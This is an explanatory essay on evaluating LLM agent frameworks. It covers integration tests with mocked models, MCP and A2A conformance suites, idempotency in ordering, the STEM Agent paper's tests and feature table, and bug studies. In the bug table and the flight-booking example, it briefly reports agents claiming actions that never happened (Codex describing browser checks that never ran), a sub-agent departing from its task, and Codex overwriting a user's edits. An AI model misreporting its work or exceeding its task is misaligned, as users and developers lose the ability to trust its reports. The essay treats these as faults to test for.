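# Evaluating agent frameworks: what integration tests, feature tables and task benchmarks show about reliability

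## Agent frameworks and the kinds of evidence offered for them

An agent framework is a software library for building agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it finishes a task. Well-known frameworks include LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They supply code that most agents need, such as code for calling tools, storing memory and passing messages between agents, so that developers do not have to write it again for each application. The people who publish frameworks offer three kinds of evidence for them: suites of software tests that pass, tables that compare features with those of rival frameworks, and scores that a complete agent earned on a set of tasks.

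Someone choosing a framework mostly wants to know how often an agent built with it will work. Integration tests, feature tables and task benchmarks bear on that in different ways, because the framework supplies only some of the parts of a running agent.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, defines an agent as an entity that uses a language model as its central decision-making component to select and carry out actions toward a goal. The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, is all the code around the model in a running agent. A framework is a set of reusable parts for building harnesses. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates frameworks from the applications that developers build on them, because the prompts, the workflow and the particular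 choice of tools come from the application. Users interact with the whole agent system, which consists of the model, harness, prompts, tools, memory and the environment in which the agent acts.

### The path of one request

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the model a prompt that combines this request with general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the current working directory. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. One tool, "shell", runs a command on the user's computer.

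The model generates output from this prompt piece by piece. The output could be a reply to the user, but in Bolin's example it is a request for a tool call. The request is a structured record that contains the tool's name, an identifier for the call and a string of arguments that includes the command "cat README.md", which prints the file. Nothing has run yet, because a model only produces text. To parse that text, the harness must recognise the record as a tool call, decode the argument string and match the name to a function it can execute. It then runs the command, wraps the printed file in another record with the same identifier, appends both records to the prompt and queries the model again.

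The loop continues until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, in this case a confirmation that the diagram is in place. Control then returns to the user. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt, so the harness also has to track the prompt's length against the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in a single query. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

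Any step on this path can go wrong. Some failures start in the harness. Bolin reports that when Codex first supported tools that outside programs supply through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, it listed those tools in an inconsistent order. The start of the prompt therefore changed from one query to the next, and the service could not reuse its earlier computation. Other failures start with the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that call a tool with the wrong parameters, and agents that fail to detect that a task is complete and repeat the same steps until something stops them. The model's output also varies between runs, so a request that succeeded once may fail later even if the code has not changed.

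### Tests, benchmarks and reliability

Engineers sort tests by how much of a system they exercise. A unit test checks one component on its own, such as the function that decodes a tool's arguments. An integration test checks that two or more components work together as specified. For example, it might check that when a record requests a tool call, the parser passes the right command to the code that runs it and the result comes back under the right identifier. An end-to-end test runs the complete system from the user's input to the final result. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic syllabus of an international certification body for software testers, uses the names component, component integration and system testing for these levels. A test at any level typically sets up inputs, runs the code and compares the result with what the tester expected.

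A conformance test checks an implementation against a published specification, such as one for a protocol through which agents exchange messages. NIST, the US standards agency, states in its *Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999) that there can be no conformance testing without a written specification. It also warns against using the results to rank products, because meeting the stated criteria does not make one product better than another.

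The model is hard to include in any of these tests because it is slow, costs money and may answer differently each time. Testers often replace it with a mock, which has the same interface but returns answers scripted in advance. Kohl and colleagues use mocks to make the "model" request a particular tool, then check what the rest of the agent does. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but it checks only how the surrounding code handles the scripted answer, not whether a real model would give it.

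Coverage is one measure of how thorough a test suite is. It is the share of code lines or branches that the suite executes, where a branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision point. A test can execute a line without showing that the line is correct. ISTQB gives the example of a division that fails only when the denominator is zero. A test with any other denominator covers the line but misses the defect.

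The mutation score directly measures how well a test suite detects faults. An engineer plants small faults in the software, one at a time, and records the share that the suite detects. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applies this technique to systems of several agents. One example is a customer-service workflow with three agents and two tools. One agent sorts incoming requests, another answers common questions and the third changes seat bookings. If a programmer accidentally deletes the handoff from the sorting agent to the question-answering agent, the program still runs and most requests still get an answer, but customers with a common question never reach the agent meant for them. A suite with no test that reaches this agent will still pass. Kahani and Bagherzadeh generated 35 variants of this workflow, each with one such change.

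Hasan and colleagues distinguish testing in this sense, which verifies that code behaves as its developers intended, from evaluation, which assesses how an agent performs. Evaluation usually uses a task benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers run a whole agent system and grade the outcome. The grader is the program, answer key, model or sometimes person that decides whether a run succeeded, and the completion rate is the share of tasks the grader marks as successfully finished. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, each task is a real problem report from a public software project. The grader runs the project's own tests, and a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

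A grader has to check the outcome of a task, not just the agent's report of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by telling the user that the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a completion rate measures their combined performance.

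Reliability is how dependably a system does what its users require under stated conditions of use. The American National Standards Institute's definition, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts, is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. The environment enters the calculation through the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a formula from safety engineering to show how the two connect. For a system that handles separate requests, the probability of failure on the next one is

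p = Σ P(x) · O(x),

where the sum runs over all possible requests x, P(x) is the frequency of request x in the operational profile, and O(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. For an agent, O(x) has to become a probability between 0 and 1, since the same request can succeed on one run and fail on another.

Suppose that an agent answers every question about an account balance correctly and mishandles one refund in ten. If refunds make up 5% of a company's requests, the probability p that a request fails is 0.5%. If they make up half, p is 5%. Assuming requests arrive independently, the same agent has about a 90% chance of handling 20 of them without a failure at the first company and about a 36% chance at the second. This is what Zhao means by calling reliability specific to the user. A benchmark's completion rate cannot simply stand in for that reliability, because the benchmark's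 designers choose its mix of tasks, and a given user's mix may be quite different.

### The STEM Agent paper

*STEM Agent* (Shen and Shen, 2026), a preprint from March 2026, presents a framework whose supporting evidence is unusually easy to separate by kind. STEM stands for "self-adapting, tool-enabled, extensible, multi-agent" and also refers to stem cells. As a stem cell can become any type of cell, the framework's undifferentiated core is supposed to specialise by acquiring protocols, tools and memories.

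The design has five layers. Callers, human or software, are at the top. Below them, a gateway receives requests through several protocols and passes them to the agent core, which uses a memory system and a layer that connects to outside tools through MCP. In their abstract, Shen and Shen list five protocols behind the gateway. A2A carries messages between agents, AG-UI streams the agent's progress to a user interface, and A2UI lets the agent compose one. They describe the other two, UCP for checkouts and AP2 for payments, as new. In their comparison with other frameworks, they also count five protocols, but they include MCP and omit A2UI.

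Inside the core, a request passes through eight phases. The agent classifies the request by intent and complexity, loads what it has learned about the caller, and looks for a stored skill that fits. If it finds a proven one, it uses that skill's plan. Otherwise, fixed rules select one of four reasoning strategies, and the agent reasons and draws up a plan. It then executes the plan through tool calls, retrying twice by default and stopping after three consecutive failures. It formats the reply to suit the caller, and a learning phase runs in the background.

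The agent learns through simple arithmetic and thresholds. A caller's profile has values for more than 20 dimensions, such as formality or risk tolerance, and each interaction moves a value one tenth of the way toward the latest signal. The agent creates a new skill when at least three past episodes share a pattern of actions and are similar enough in topic. Once a skill has succeeded three times and has a success rate of at least 60%, it may bypass reasoning and planning. A skill created this way is removed if its success rate is below 30% after ten or more uses.

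Shen and Shen report that all 413 tests for this design, in 37 files, pass in a total of 2.92 seconds. They list unit tests for the core engines, integration tests for the protocol handlers, and tests of the memory system, the MCP connection, the security code and the adapters for other frameworks. The protocol tests check, among other things, that A2A messages follow the required format and that AG-UI events arrive in the right order. The paper also lists "end-to-end" tests of the gateway, but does not describe them as runs of an agent on users' tasks.

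Shen and Shen are cautious about what their tests show. They write that "test count alone does not guarantee correctness", but that the breadth of coverage across the five layers "provides confidence in cross-component integration". Coverage here means that every layer has tests. They don't report line coverage, branch coverage or a mutation score. They also don't say how many of the 413 tests, if any, used a mock in place of the language model. They mention mocked inference only in their analysis of overhead, where they argue that the protocol handlers add little work because they all pass requests to the same core.

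The other support is a table that compares STEM Agent with AutoGen, MetaGPT, CrewAI and LangChain on five features. The authors label it a feature comparison, not a performance benchmark. The frameworks in such a table change quickly. In the month before the preprint, Microsoft (2026) announced that Agent Framework, its successor to AutoGen, had reached release candidate, with all the features planned for version 1.0 complete. According to *Microsoft Ships Agent Framework 1.0*, AutoGen now receives only security patches and bug fixes.

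The first limitation Shen and Shen list is that they ran no end-to-end task-completion benchmark, such as MAFBench, which compares multi-agent frameworks. They also ran no user studies. They acknowledge that nobody outside the project has adopted UCP or AP2, and that the in-memory stores would need additional locking under heavy simultaneous use.

Different questions about such a framework need different evidence, as the example of a purchase shows. UCP requires each checkout request to carry a key, so that a request sent twice does not open two checkout sessions. Integration and conformance tests check whether the code follows rules like this, and Shen and Shen list tests of this behaviour. A feature table records whether the framework and its rivals offer checkouts at all. To find out whether the agent orders the right kettle when a shopper asks for a blue one under $40, someone has to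 run the whole system with a real model and have a grader inspect the order, as in a task benchmark. Reliability concerns how many of the next thousand shoppers, with their own budgets, typing errors and changes of mind, will get what they asked for. Measuring it requires an estimate of what shoppers ask for and how often, as well as a count of the failures.

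## The case for integration and conformance tests

STEM Agent's 413 tests finish in under three seconds, so a developer can run them after every edit. That speed is a good part of the case for integration tests. When a mock replaces the model and a test fails right after an edit, the edit is the likely cause. Task benchmarks are much worse at identifying the cause of a failure, because a drop in the completion rate from, say, 71% to 68% might come from a broken parser, a new model version or chance.

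Testing an agent's parts also narrows down where a fault lies. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, describe an agent that fails to book a flight and a hotel. An outside observer sees only that there is no booking. Tests of the tools and their connection to the rest of the agent can show whether the cause was wrong credentials or a full flight. Kohl and colleagues first run many component tests, which use few resources, then integration tests, then a few tests of the whole agent. If tests at one level fail, the process stops and the faulty version does not reach users.

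Integration tests can also catch framework bugs that a capable model works around. Suppose a framework's file-reading tool fails on any path that contains a space. The model calls the tool, gets an error, and reads the file with a shell command instead. A benchmark's grader counts the task as a success, but the bug adds an extra model call each time and will matter more in an agent without a shell. An integration test that calls the tool with such a path fails immediately.

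*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines bug reports from four agent projects. It found that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, often returns a tool's error to the model so the model can try again. The user may never learn of the error if the next attempt works, and the agent may loop if it fails. In one report, the agent tried to replace text that did not match the file, reread the file, and repeated the mistake until it reached its iteration limit or the user closed the session.

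### One test, step by step

Kohl and colleagues sketch a test for an agent that a user asks to "show me events in Munich next week". The agent has a tool, `search_events`, that takes a city and a date. The test should check that when the model calls this tool, the rest of the agent handles the call correctly. With the details filled in, the test could run as follows.

The tester first scripts two model replies. The first is a tool call to `search_events` with "Munich" and a date as arguments. The second is an ordinary text message, which ends the turn. The agent's code sends the mock model a prompt as usual and receives the first scripted reply.

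The agent's real code handles everything that happens next. The parser decodes the tool call, and the dispatcher, which matches tool names to functions, finds `search_events` and runs it. The tester may replace that function with one that returns two fixed events, to avoid depending on a live website. But Kohl and colleagues warn that a test in which every interacting component is a mock reveals very little about the integration. Here the parser and dispatcher have to be real because they are the code being tested.

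The agent records a trace of each turn, from the user's input to the agent's answer. Kohl and colleagues use OpenTelemetry for this, a widely used system for recording what a program does. A trace consists of "spans", one for each significant operation, such as a memory lookup, a model query or a tool call. Each span holds the operation's name, its start and end times, and details such as the arguments.

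The tester then writes assertions, which are statements about the trace that must be true for the test to pass. The trace should contain one call to `search_events`, with the right city and date. The test should also check the state after the call. A search changes nothing in the outside world, so the relevant state is the prompt. The second query to the model should contain the two events, under the same identifier as the original request. If a tool writes data, the tester should check that data. In one test by Kohl and colleagues, a driver reports a new phone number, and the assertion checks that the agent called the update tool with that number. A stricter test would also read the customer's record back, since a correct call to a broken tool leaves the old number in place.

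Finally, the tester checks the error path by changing the script so that the tool call omits the city. The test then asserts that the dispatcher rejects the call before the function runs, that the model receives a message naming the missing argument, and that the agent stops after a set number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues describe a CrewAI bug that this last test would have caught. CrewAI has a tool that lets one agent ask another a question, and the model sometimes left out the name of the coworker to ask. The harness filled the gap with `None`, Python's empty value, and ran the tool anyway. Users saw only the message "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'" and shared workarounds that helped some people but not others. A scripted reply without the coworker's name reproduces the bug every time.

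### Tests against a published specification

Conformance tests use a published specification to define what counts as correct, instead of leaving that to the developer as the Munich test does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a good example of such a specification because its rules are concrete.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July 2026 version, a tool call sent over HTTP must repeat the method and the tool's name in two headers, so that a gateway can route it without reading the body. The specification's *Tools* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also requires every request to include certain metadata, such as the protocol version. Anyone can check these rules by reading the messages, without seeing the code that produced them.

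The Model Context Protocol's official suite, *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, tests both clients, which send requests, and servers, which answer them. In *Conformance Testing*, alexhancock, a developer working on the protocol's Rust library, posted results from a first run against a server. Among other things, the run checked whether the server answers a ping, lists its tools and returns simple text from a tool call.

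A conformance suite is useful only to the extent that it matches the specification. The Model Context Protocol project therefore requires a test for any change to behaviour that others can observe in the messages. Before the change becomes final, it also needs a file that lists every "must" and "should" in the new text, each with either a check or a reason for not checking it. The project argues that without this rule, a library could be "100% compliant" while missing major features. If a test and the specification disagree, the specification takes precedence and the test is treated as a bug. According to Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of the protocol, the July 2026 version is the first released under this rule.

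The results affect which tier an official library can reach. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a 100% pass rate for the top tier and 80% for the next, counting only required tests that apply to the library and leaving out disputed ones. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in an August 2026 audit, the PHP library's server code passed all 67 tests, while its client code passed 10 of 50. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned authorization, the process by which a client gets permission to use a server. These results tell the library's developers to work mainly on authorization, which they could not learn from a completion rate of 20%.

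Agent2Agent (A2A) has a similar suite. The A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* separates mandatory from optional requirements and selects tests according to the agent's "card", which declares what the agent supports. For example, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent whose card does not promise push notifications must answer any request for them with a specific error. Instructions for the suite on SkillsMP, a site that collects instructions for agents, recommend running the mandatory tests first. The suite reports the status of each requirement separately.

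Two libraries can pass conformance tests and still fail to work together if they interpret an ambiguous sentence in the specification differently. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that its tests have sometimes revealed disagreements between supposedly compliant libraries. A2A has a separate kit, A2A Project's *ITK* (2026), that tests whether different libraries and versions work together.

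None of these rules concern whether an answer is any good. A server that returned badgers for every search for otters could conform perfectly.

### Ordering one kettle

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Orders need this property, and agents make it harder to get right.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a kettle. The model requests a tool called `create_order`, and the shop's server records order 1001, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness cannot detect whether the request or the reply was lost, so it sends the request again. Without a safeguard, this orders a second kettle. The usual safeguard is a key, a unique string sent with the request. The server stores the key with the order, and when the same key arrives again, it returns order 1001 instead of creating another.

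To test this, the tester scripts a model reply that requests the order, and replaces the network with a stand-in that delivers the first request but drops the shop's response. Afterwards, the trace should contain two requests with the same key, the shop's database should hold one order, and the agent should have received the number 1001. A second test should send two identical orders with different keys, which must produce two orders. This test is needed because some shoppers want two of the same item, and a server that merged all similar orders would pass the first test.

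The model can also cause the repetition. If the harness reports the lost connection to the model, the model may request `create_order` again, which makes a new tool call with a new identifier. A harness that builds its key from that identifier will send a different key, and the shop will create order 1002. The earlier test misses this fault because the harness, not the model, repeated the request. To expose it, the tester has to script two model replies that request the same purchase. Tying the key to the shopper's purchase instead of the tool call might fix the fault.

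A conformance suite can only test for what the protocol requires. UCP, the checkout protocol in STEM Agent, requires an idempotency key, so a test can check for one. MCP doesn't. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes security guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". Yet repeated requests are a normal part of the July 2026 version of MCP. When a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server asks for it and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. In March, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026) proposed a standard key for tool calls, but the proposal was closed without being merged. An MCP library could therefore pass every conformance test and an agent built with it could still order the same kettle twice, so the agent's developers have to write their own test for duplicate orders.

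### What this kind of testing finds

A bug in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, shows how easily a check for duplicates can fail. LlamaIndex has a store for facts, each made up of two things and the relation between them, and adding the same fact twice should leave one copy. The store kept facts as lists but checked for duplicates using tuples, another Python type, and Python never treats a list and a tuple as equal. The check therefore never found a duplicate, and every repeated insertion silently added another copy.

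*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found this bug by generating tests for agent frameworks. It collects a function's source code, documentation, declared types and examples of use in real projects. A language model uses these to write tests with valid but unusual inputs and assertions about the result. Here the assertion was that inserting the same fact twice leaves one fact. A test can also fail because the model misunderstood what the function is for, so LogicHunter gives each suspicious failure to an agent that reads the documentation and source and runs its own code. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four independent sessions confirm it.

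This process found 40 previously unknown bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. The frameworks' developers have confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Only 8 raised an unexpected error. In the other 32, the code ran to the end but did the wrong thing. Connections to models and outside services had the most bugs, with 14, followed by workflows and memory with 8 each. Four existing test generators reported no bugs in the same frameworks.

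These results support the claim that agent frameworks contain ordinary programming errors that testers can find without running a model in the agent. They are weaker evidence of how much the errors matter. Long and colleagues point to a real agent system that uses the LlamaIndex store to help select tools, and argue that duplicate facts could bias the selection. That is plausible, but they did not count failed tasks. Automatic testing also produces many false alarms. When two developers checked a sample of 1,000 distinct test failures by hand, only 28 came from real bugs in the frameworks, which is why LogicHunter needs its elaborate second stage.

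Chen and colleagues studied a different kind of fault, which appears only when the model gives a certain reply and the harness mishandles it. They collected 32,373 issues from the public trackers of Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI, then kept the 3,037 bug reports that involved a model call and had enough discussion to analyse. They read these and found 255 such faults (8.4%), which they sorted by the model behaviour that triggered them.

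| Model behaviour | Bugs | Most common symptom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from an instruction | 67 | Silent error (54) | A Codex sub-agent starts more sub-agents instead of doing its own task |
| Gives a tool an unexpected argument value | 62 | Crash or retry loop (19 each) | A commit message contains backticks, and the shell runs the text between them as a command |
| Replies in a format the parser does not expect | 49 | Crash (21) | A model on LangChain offers help in plain prose where the parser needs labelled steps |
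| Takes a valid action the harness cannot manage | 23 | Crash (13) | A command times out but leaves a process running, and Codex keeps waiting |
| Reports something that did not happen | 20 | Silent error (18) | Codex describes browser checks that never ran |
| Returns nothing | 12 | Error message as output (5) | Gemini CLI drops the user's latest prompt |
| Fills the context window | 11 | Crash (6) | A CrewAI agent retrieves 10,000 records when the user wants one |
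| Uses a tool or argument name that does not exist | 11 | Crash (6) | A model on LangChain requests an unknown tool |

Across all eight rows, silent errors were the most common symptom, with 108 cases, ahead of 71 crashes.

The best evidence for scripted tests is that the same model behaviour causes different failures in different harnesses. Unexpected argument values caused a crash in 11 of 12 LangChain cases, a retry loop in 13 of 29 Gemini CLI cases, and a raw error message in the output in 5 of 7 CrewAI cases. What the user saw depended on the code that received the bad value, and a developer can test that code with a scripted reply. Many of the fixes that developers accepted are also local changes to harness code. One makes Gemini CLI reject a missing file path, and another lets LangChain accept "Not relevant (NO)" where it had required a plain yes or no. Chen and colleagues recommend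 saving the reply that triggered a bug and replaying it through a mock, so that developers can check a fix without waiting for the model to repeat the mistake.

The remaining 2,782 reports arguably also support the case. The researchers judged that those bugs did not depend on any specific model reply, so a tester would not need a real model to reproduce them, but would still have to recreate other conditions, such as a dropped connection.

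### Do developers only test what is easy?

The main objection to relying on such tests is that developers write them for the parts that are easy to test. Hasan and colleagues analysed the tests of 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications, and found that deterministic components such as tools and workflows receive over 70% of the testing effort. The part that uses the model to plan the agent's actions receives less than 5%, and prompts appear in about 1% of tests.

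Hasan and colleagues also identified ten recurring patterns in how developers write the tests. Most are old, such as the membership test, which checks that a result contains an expected item without requiring an exact match, and the negative test, which checks that the code handles bad input properly. Methods designed for unpredictable output are rare. DeepEval, a library for scoring what a model writes, appears in around 1% of tests.

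Hasan and colleagues use an invented home assistant called HomeBot to show what this neglect could lead to. When a user says "It's too dark to read", HomeBot turns on the lights. Then the provider updates the model without notice, and HomeBot starts asking whether the user would like the reading lamp on. The tools still work and the code has not changed, and the developer has no test that would detect the new behavior.

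One reply is that the pattern makes sense. Hasan and colleagues call it a "rational but incomplete adaptation to non-determinism". Developers soon learn to ignore failures if a test fails one time in ten when nothing is wrong with the code, so it is reasonable to put exact checks where exact answers exist. Framework developers also don't write the prompts or choose the models for the applications that people will build with their framework. And the share of tests that cover a component doesn't measure how much of the project's risk lies there. A project may have fifty tools and three prompts, and its developers may evaluate the prompts outside the unit tests that Hasan and colleagues studied.

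This reply works better for frameworks than for applications. An application's developers write its prompts and choose its model, so they have more reason to test both. But tools and similar resources account for 40.1% of the tests in applications, compared with 29.7% in frameworks. The bug reports suggest that the gap matters. Departures from instructions are the largest group in Chen and colleagues' data, and four in five of them are silent. Developers accepted a fix to the harness in 11 of these 67 cases and blamed the model in 22. In one of those 22, Codex had overwritten a user's changes to a file. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before each edit, but an OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". If that is right, a test with a scripted model won't show whether the problem has been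 fixed.

### When the real model departs from the script

In the Munich test, the mock returns its call to `search_events` regardless of the prompt, so a pass doesn't show whether a real model would make that call. If a developer replaced the tool's description with nonsense, the test would still pass unless it also checked the prompt.

Real models also produce replies that no tester thought to script, such as the commit message with backticks. That message was valid text, and the harness failed only because it passed the text through a shell. Once someone has reported such a bug, writing a test for it is easy. Kohl and colleagues suggest routinely turning the recorded trace of a customer's complaint into a test that fails until someone fixes the problem. A suite built this way gets closer to what real models do, but it always reflects the behavior of earlier models. After a model update,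 the old replies may become rare and new ones may replace them.

Kohl and colleagues also mix scripted and real replies. In a test of their assistant for drivers, a mock supplies the greeting and the vehicle check, and the real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres next Monday. The test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked the right one, regardless of how it worded its answer. The same approach lets them ask a question in German or Chinese and check for the same tool call. This is only useful with a real model, because a mock's reply does not depend on the question.

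Their evidence that all this improves agents is weak. They report that their developers find the causes of failures faster, but they did not compare projects with and without such tests, and they say that a large study is still needed. Tests that use the real model are also slower and less repeatable than scripted ones. One correct booking of the winter tyres shows that the agent can do the task, but the developer has to run the test many more times to find out how often it succeeds.

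## The case for feature comparison tables

A test can only check a function that exists. Suppose a retailer wants its agent to pass delivery problems to a courier's agent, and the courier accepts requests only through A2A. A framework without A2A support is the wrong choice however many tests it passes, unless the retailer wants to write that support itself. The retailer can check a feature table for A2A support in a minute.

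Testing frameworks by experiment costs far more than comparing their documented features. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and complex runs at $5 to $15 each, one such check costs $25,000 to $75,000. Few teams would spend that on each of ten frameworks if they could first rule out seven by reading documentation for an afternoon.

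Tables can also show design differences that a completion rate doesn't. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten frameworks by their central mechanism. LangGraph represents a workflow as a graph of steps, AutoGen as a conversation between agents, and CrewAI as a crew whose members have roles and tasks. LangGraph also has breakpoints, where the agent waits for a person's approval, which is why Wang and colleagues consider it well suited to medical diagnosis. Two frameworks could have the same completion rate even if only one lets a doctor stop the agent from issuing a prescription.

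### STEM Agent's table, cell by cell

A table's claims are specific enough for readers to check. This is the one in the STEM Agent paper, with the column names spelled out:

| Framework | Standardized protocols | Adapts to each caller | Types of memory | Learns new skills | Commerce protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 1 | No | 1 | No | No |
| MetaGPT | 1 | No | 1 | No | No |
| CrewAI | 1 | No | 1 | No | No |
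| LangChain | 1 | No | 2 | No | No |
| STEM Agent | 3 + 2 | Yes | 4 | Yes | Yes |

Shen and Shen chose the table's five columns, and STEM Agent leads in all of them. They don't give the versions of the other frameworks or their sources for the table's entries.

Shen and Shen define a standardized protocol as one with a published specification that someone outside the project maintains. A2A, AG-UI and MCP meet this definition. The "+ 2" refers to UCP and AP2, which they present as their own, so by their definition the entry should be 3.

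It is also unclear whether UCP and AP2 are new. Google announced a Universal Commerce Protocol about ten weeks before the preprint. The sample checkout request in *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) has an idempotency key, a request ID and a UCP-Agent header, and STEM Agent's UCP requires the same three. A public payment protocol announced in September 2025 is also called AP2, and it authorizes purchases through "mandates", as STEM Agent's version does. Shen and Shen cite neither public protocol. If STEM Agent implements the public protocols, they are not its own proposals, and the entry could be 5 if the code conforms to them. If it implements private protocols with the same names, a shop that supports Google's UCP may not be able to take STEM Agent's orders.

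The other frameworks' entries in this column look too low. Shen and Shen credit each with one protocol but don't name it. CrewAI's *A2A Agent Delegation* describes agents that can send and receive A2A requests, and AG-UI began as a partnership that included CrewAI and LangGraph. CrewAI therefore supports at least two of the three established protocols. LangChain's Agent Server supports both MCP and A2A, but it is a separate product from the core library, so it is debatable whether that support belongs in the LangChain row. Some of this support may also be newer than the preprint.

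A count of protocols also leaves out their versions. STEM Agent implements A2A 0.3.0, while LangChain's server uses 1.0 and still accepts requests from 0.3 clients. On CrewAI's hosted platform, A2A servers are in "early release", and CrewAI warns that their interfaces may change. Two agents that use the same version may still need extra work to connect. STEM Agent publishes its agent card as `agent.json`, but the usual address in CrewAI's documentation ends in `agent-card.json`, so a developer who pointed CrewAI at that address would not find STEM Agent's card.

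The memory column has a similar problem. A CrewAI help page lists four types of memory: short-term, long-term, entity and contextual. According to CrewAI's *Memory*, a single class has since replaced them. CrewAI's entry could therefore be 4 or 1 depending on the version. The number fell because the developers simplified their software, and neither number indicates whether an agent will remember a detail such as a customer's nut allergy.

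STEM Agent is the only framework in the table with a "yes" for adapting to callers and for learning skills. This is useful to a developer who wants those features, if the other frameworks really lack them. But STEM Agent adapts to callers by keeping a moving average for each trait. If a caller who liked long answers suddenly wants short ones, the stored value takes seven interactions to move halfway. Shen and Shen acknowledge that this method can't represent a caller with several distinct sets of preferences, such as someone who wants brief answers at work and long ones at home. Skill learning could even be a disadvantage on some requests, since a learned skill that fails 40% of the time may still bypass the agent's reasoning.

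The commerce column gives credit for UCP and AP2 a second time, after the "+ 2" in the first column.

### Different columns, different winner

A bank that wants an agent to help with loan applications might choose three other columns: whether a run can continue after an interruption, whether the agent can pause for human review, and whether it supports A2A 1.0. LangChain's Agent Server has all three, so it wins this table 3–0. Shen and Shen describe no way to resume an interrupted run. They mention automatic approval for payments below a set amount, but no general pause for review, and they use A2A 0.3.0.

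A small team with little money could reasonably add a column for free deployment to its feature table. STEM Agent's code is free under the MIT License, whereas LangChain's deployment service for Agent Server requires a Plus plan or above. STEM Agent may also be the better choice if the team wants its agent to take payments.

Adding up ticks gives every feature equal weight, which suits almost nobody. The bank may not care about checkouts, but it could not use a framework that lacks human review, whatever other features it has.

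### Tables in papers about testing tools

Papers about tools for evaluating agents follow the same pattern. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that runs agents from different frameworks on the same benchmarks. Its table compares twelve libraries in eight columns. MASEval has a tick in all eight, and no other library has more than four.

Three of the columns (evaluation of whole systems, "bring your own" components and trace-first evaluation) are also among MASEval's five design principles. The table has no columns for the areas where the paper's text suggests MASEval would do worse. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that it takes more initial setup than libraries that make more choices for the user, and that it lacks ready-made dashboards and built-in experiment tracking.

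Their table is still more careful than STEM Agent's because it defines each column and has a symbol for partial support. However, a tick can mean either that a function is built in or that the library is designed so that users can add it, and that difference matters a lot to a user with little time.

AgentAssay checks whether an agent has become worse after a change. Bhardwaj compares it with five alternatives in a table of thirteen features, and AgentAssay has far more of them than any of the others. One of the features is "Published paper", which has no bearing on finding faults. Several others, including confidence intervals, adaptive stopping and Bayesian analysis, are parts of one statistical approach, so listing them separately counts that approach several times. In the text, Bhardwaj credits the closest rival, agentrial, with drift detection, adapters for seven frameworks and integration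 with automated release systems, but the table has no row for any of these.

People often build a tool because the existing ones lack something, and then list what was missing in a feature table, so a table that favors the new tool needn't be dishonest. It is a reasonable summary of what is new about the tool, but a poor guide to which tool to choose, because the developers picked the features after deciding what to build.

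### Columns based on developers' needs

Wang and colleagues based their table's columns on what developers discuss. They used 1,575 agent projects on GitHub to identify ten widely used frameworks. They then collected 11,910 discussions from projects related to those frameworks, labelled the praise and complaints in them, and grouped the labels into five needs.

| Need | Share of discussions | Main finding |
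|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 28.4% | AutoGen and LangChain are best for quick prototypes |
| Clear, reusable building blocks | 21.1% | AutoGen and LangChain lead in dividing up tasks and coordinating agents |
| Low learning cost | 18.7% | LangChain and CrewAI are easiest for beginners |
| Easy maintenance | 14.5% | AutoGen and LangChain are the most complex to maintain |
| Good performance | 12.3% | All ten frameworks have weaknesses |

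No framework in this table is best overall. AutoGen and LangChain lead in the first two rows but do worst in the fourth, a row that matters to a team that expects to run its agent for years. An advantage also may not last. In the discussions, about 42% of developers reported that LangChain's nested layers slowed them down on complex or unusual work, and one complained that "a single change required traversing seven layers of code structure".

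A table with well-chosen columns can still have doubtful entries. Wang and colleagues praise CrewAI's documentation in one of their numbered findings but call it insufficient in the text just above it. Their data also included 6,006 discussions about LangChain and only 224 about CrewAI, so they had much less evidence for some frameworks than for others.

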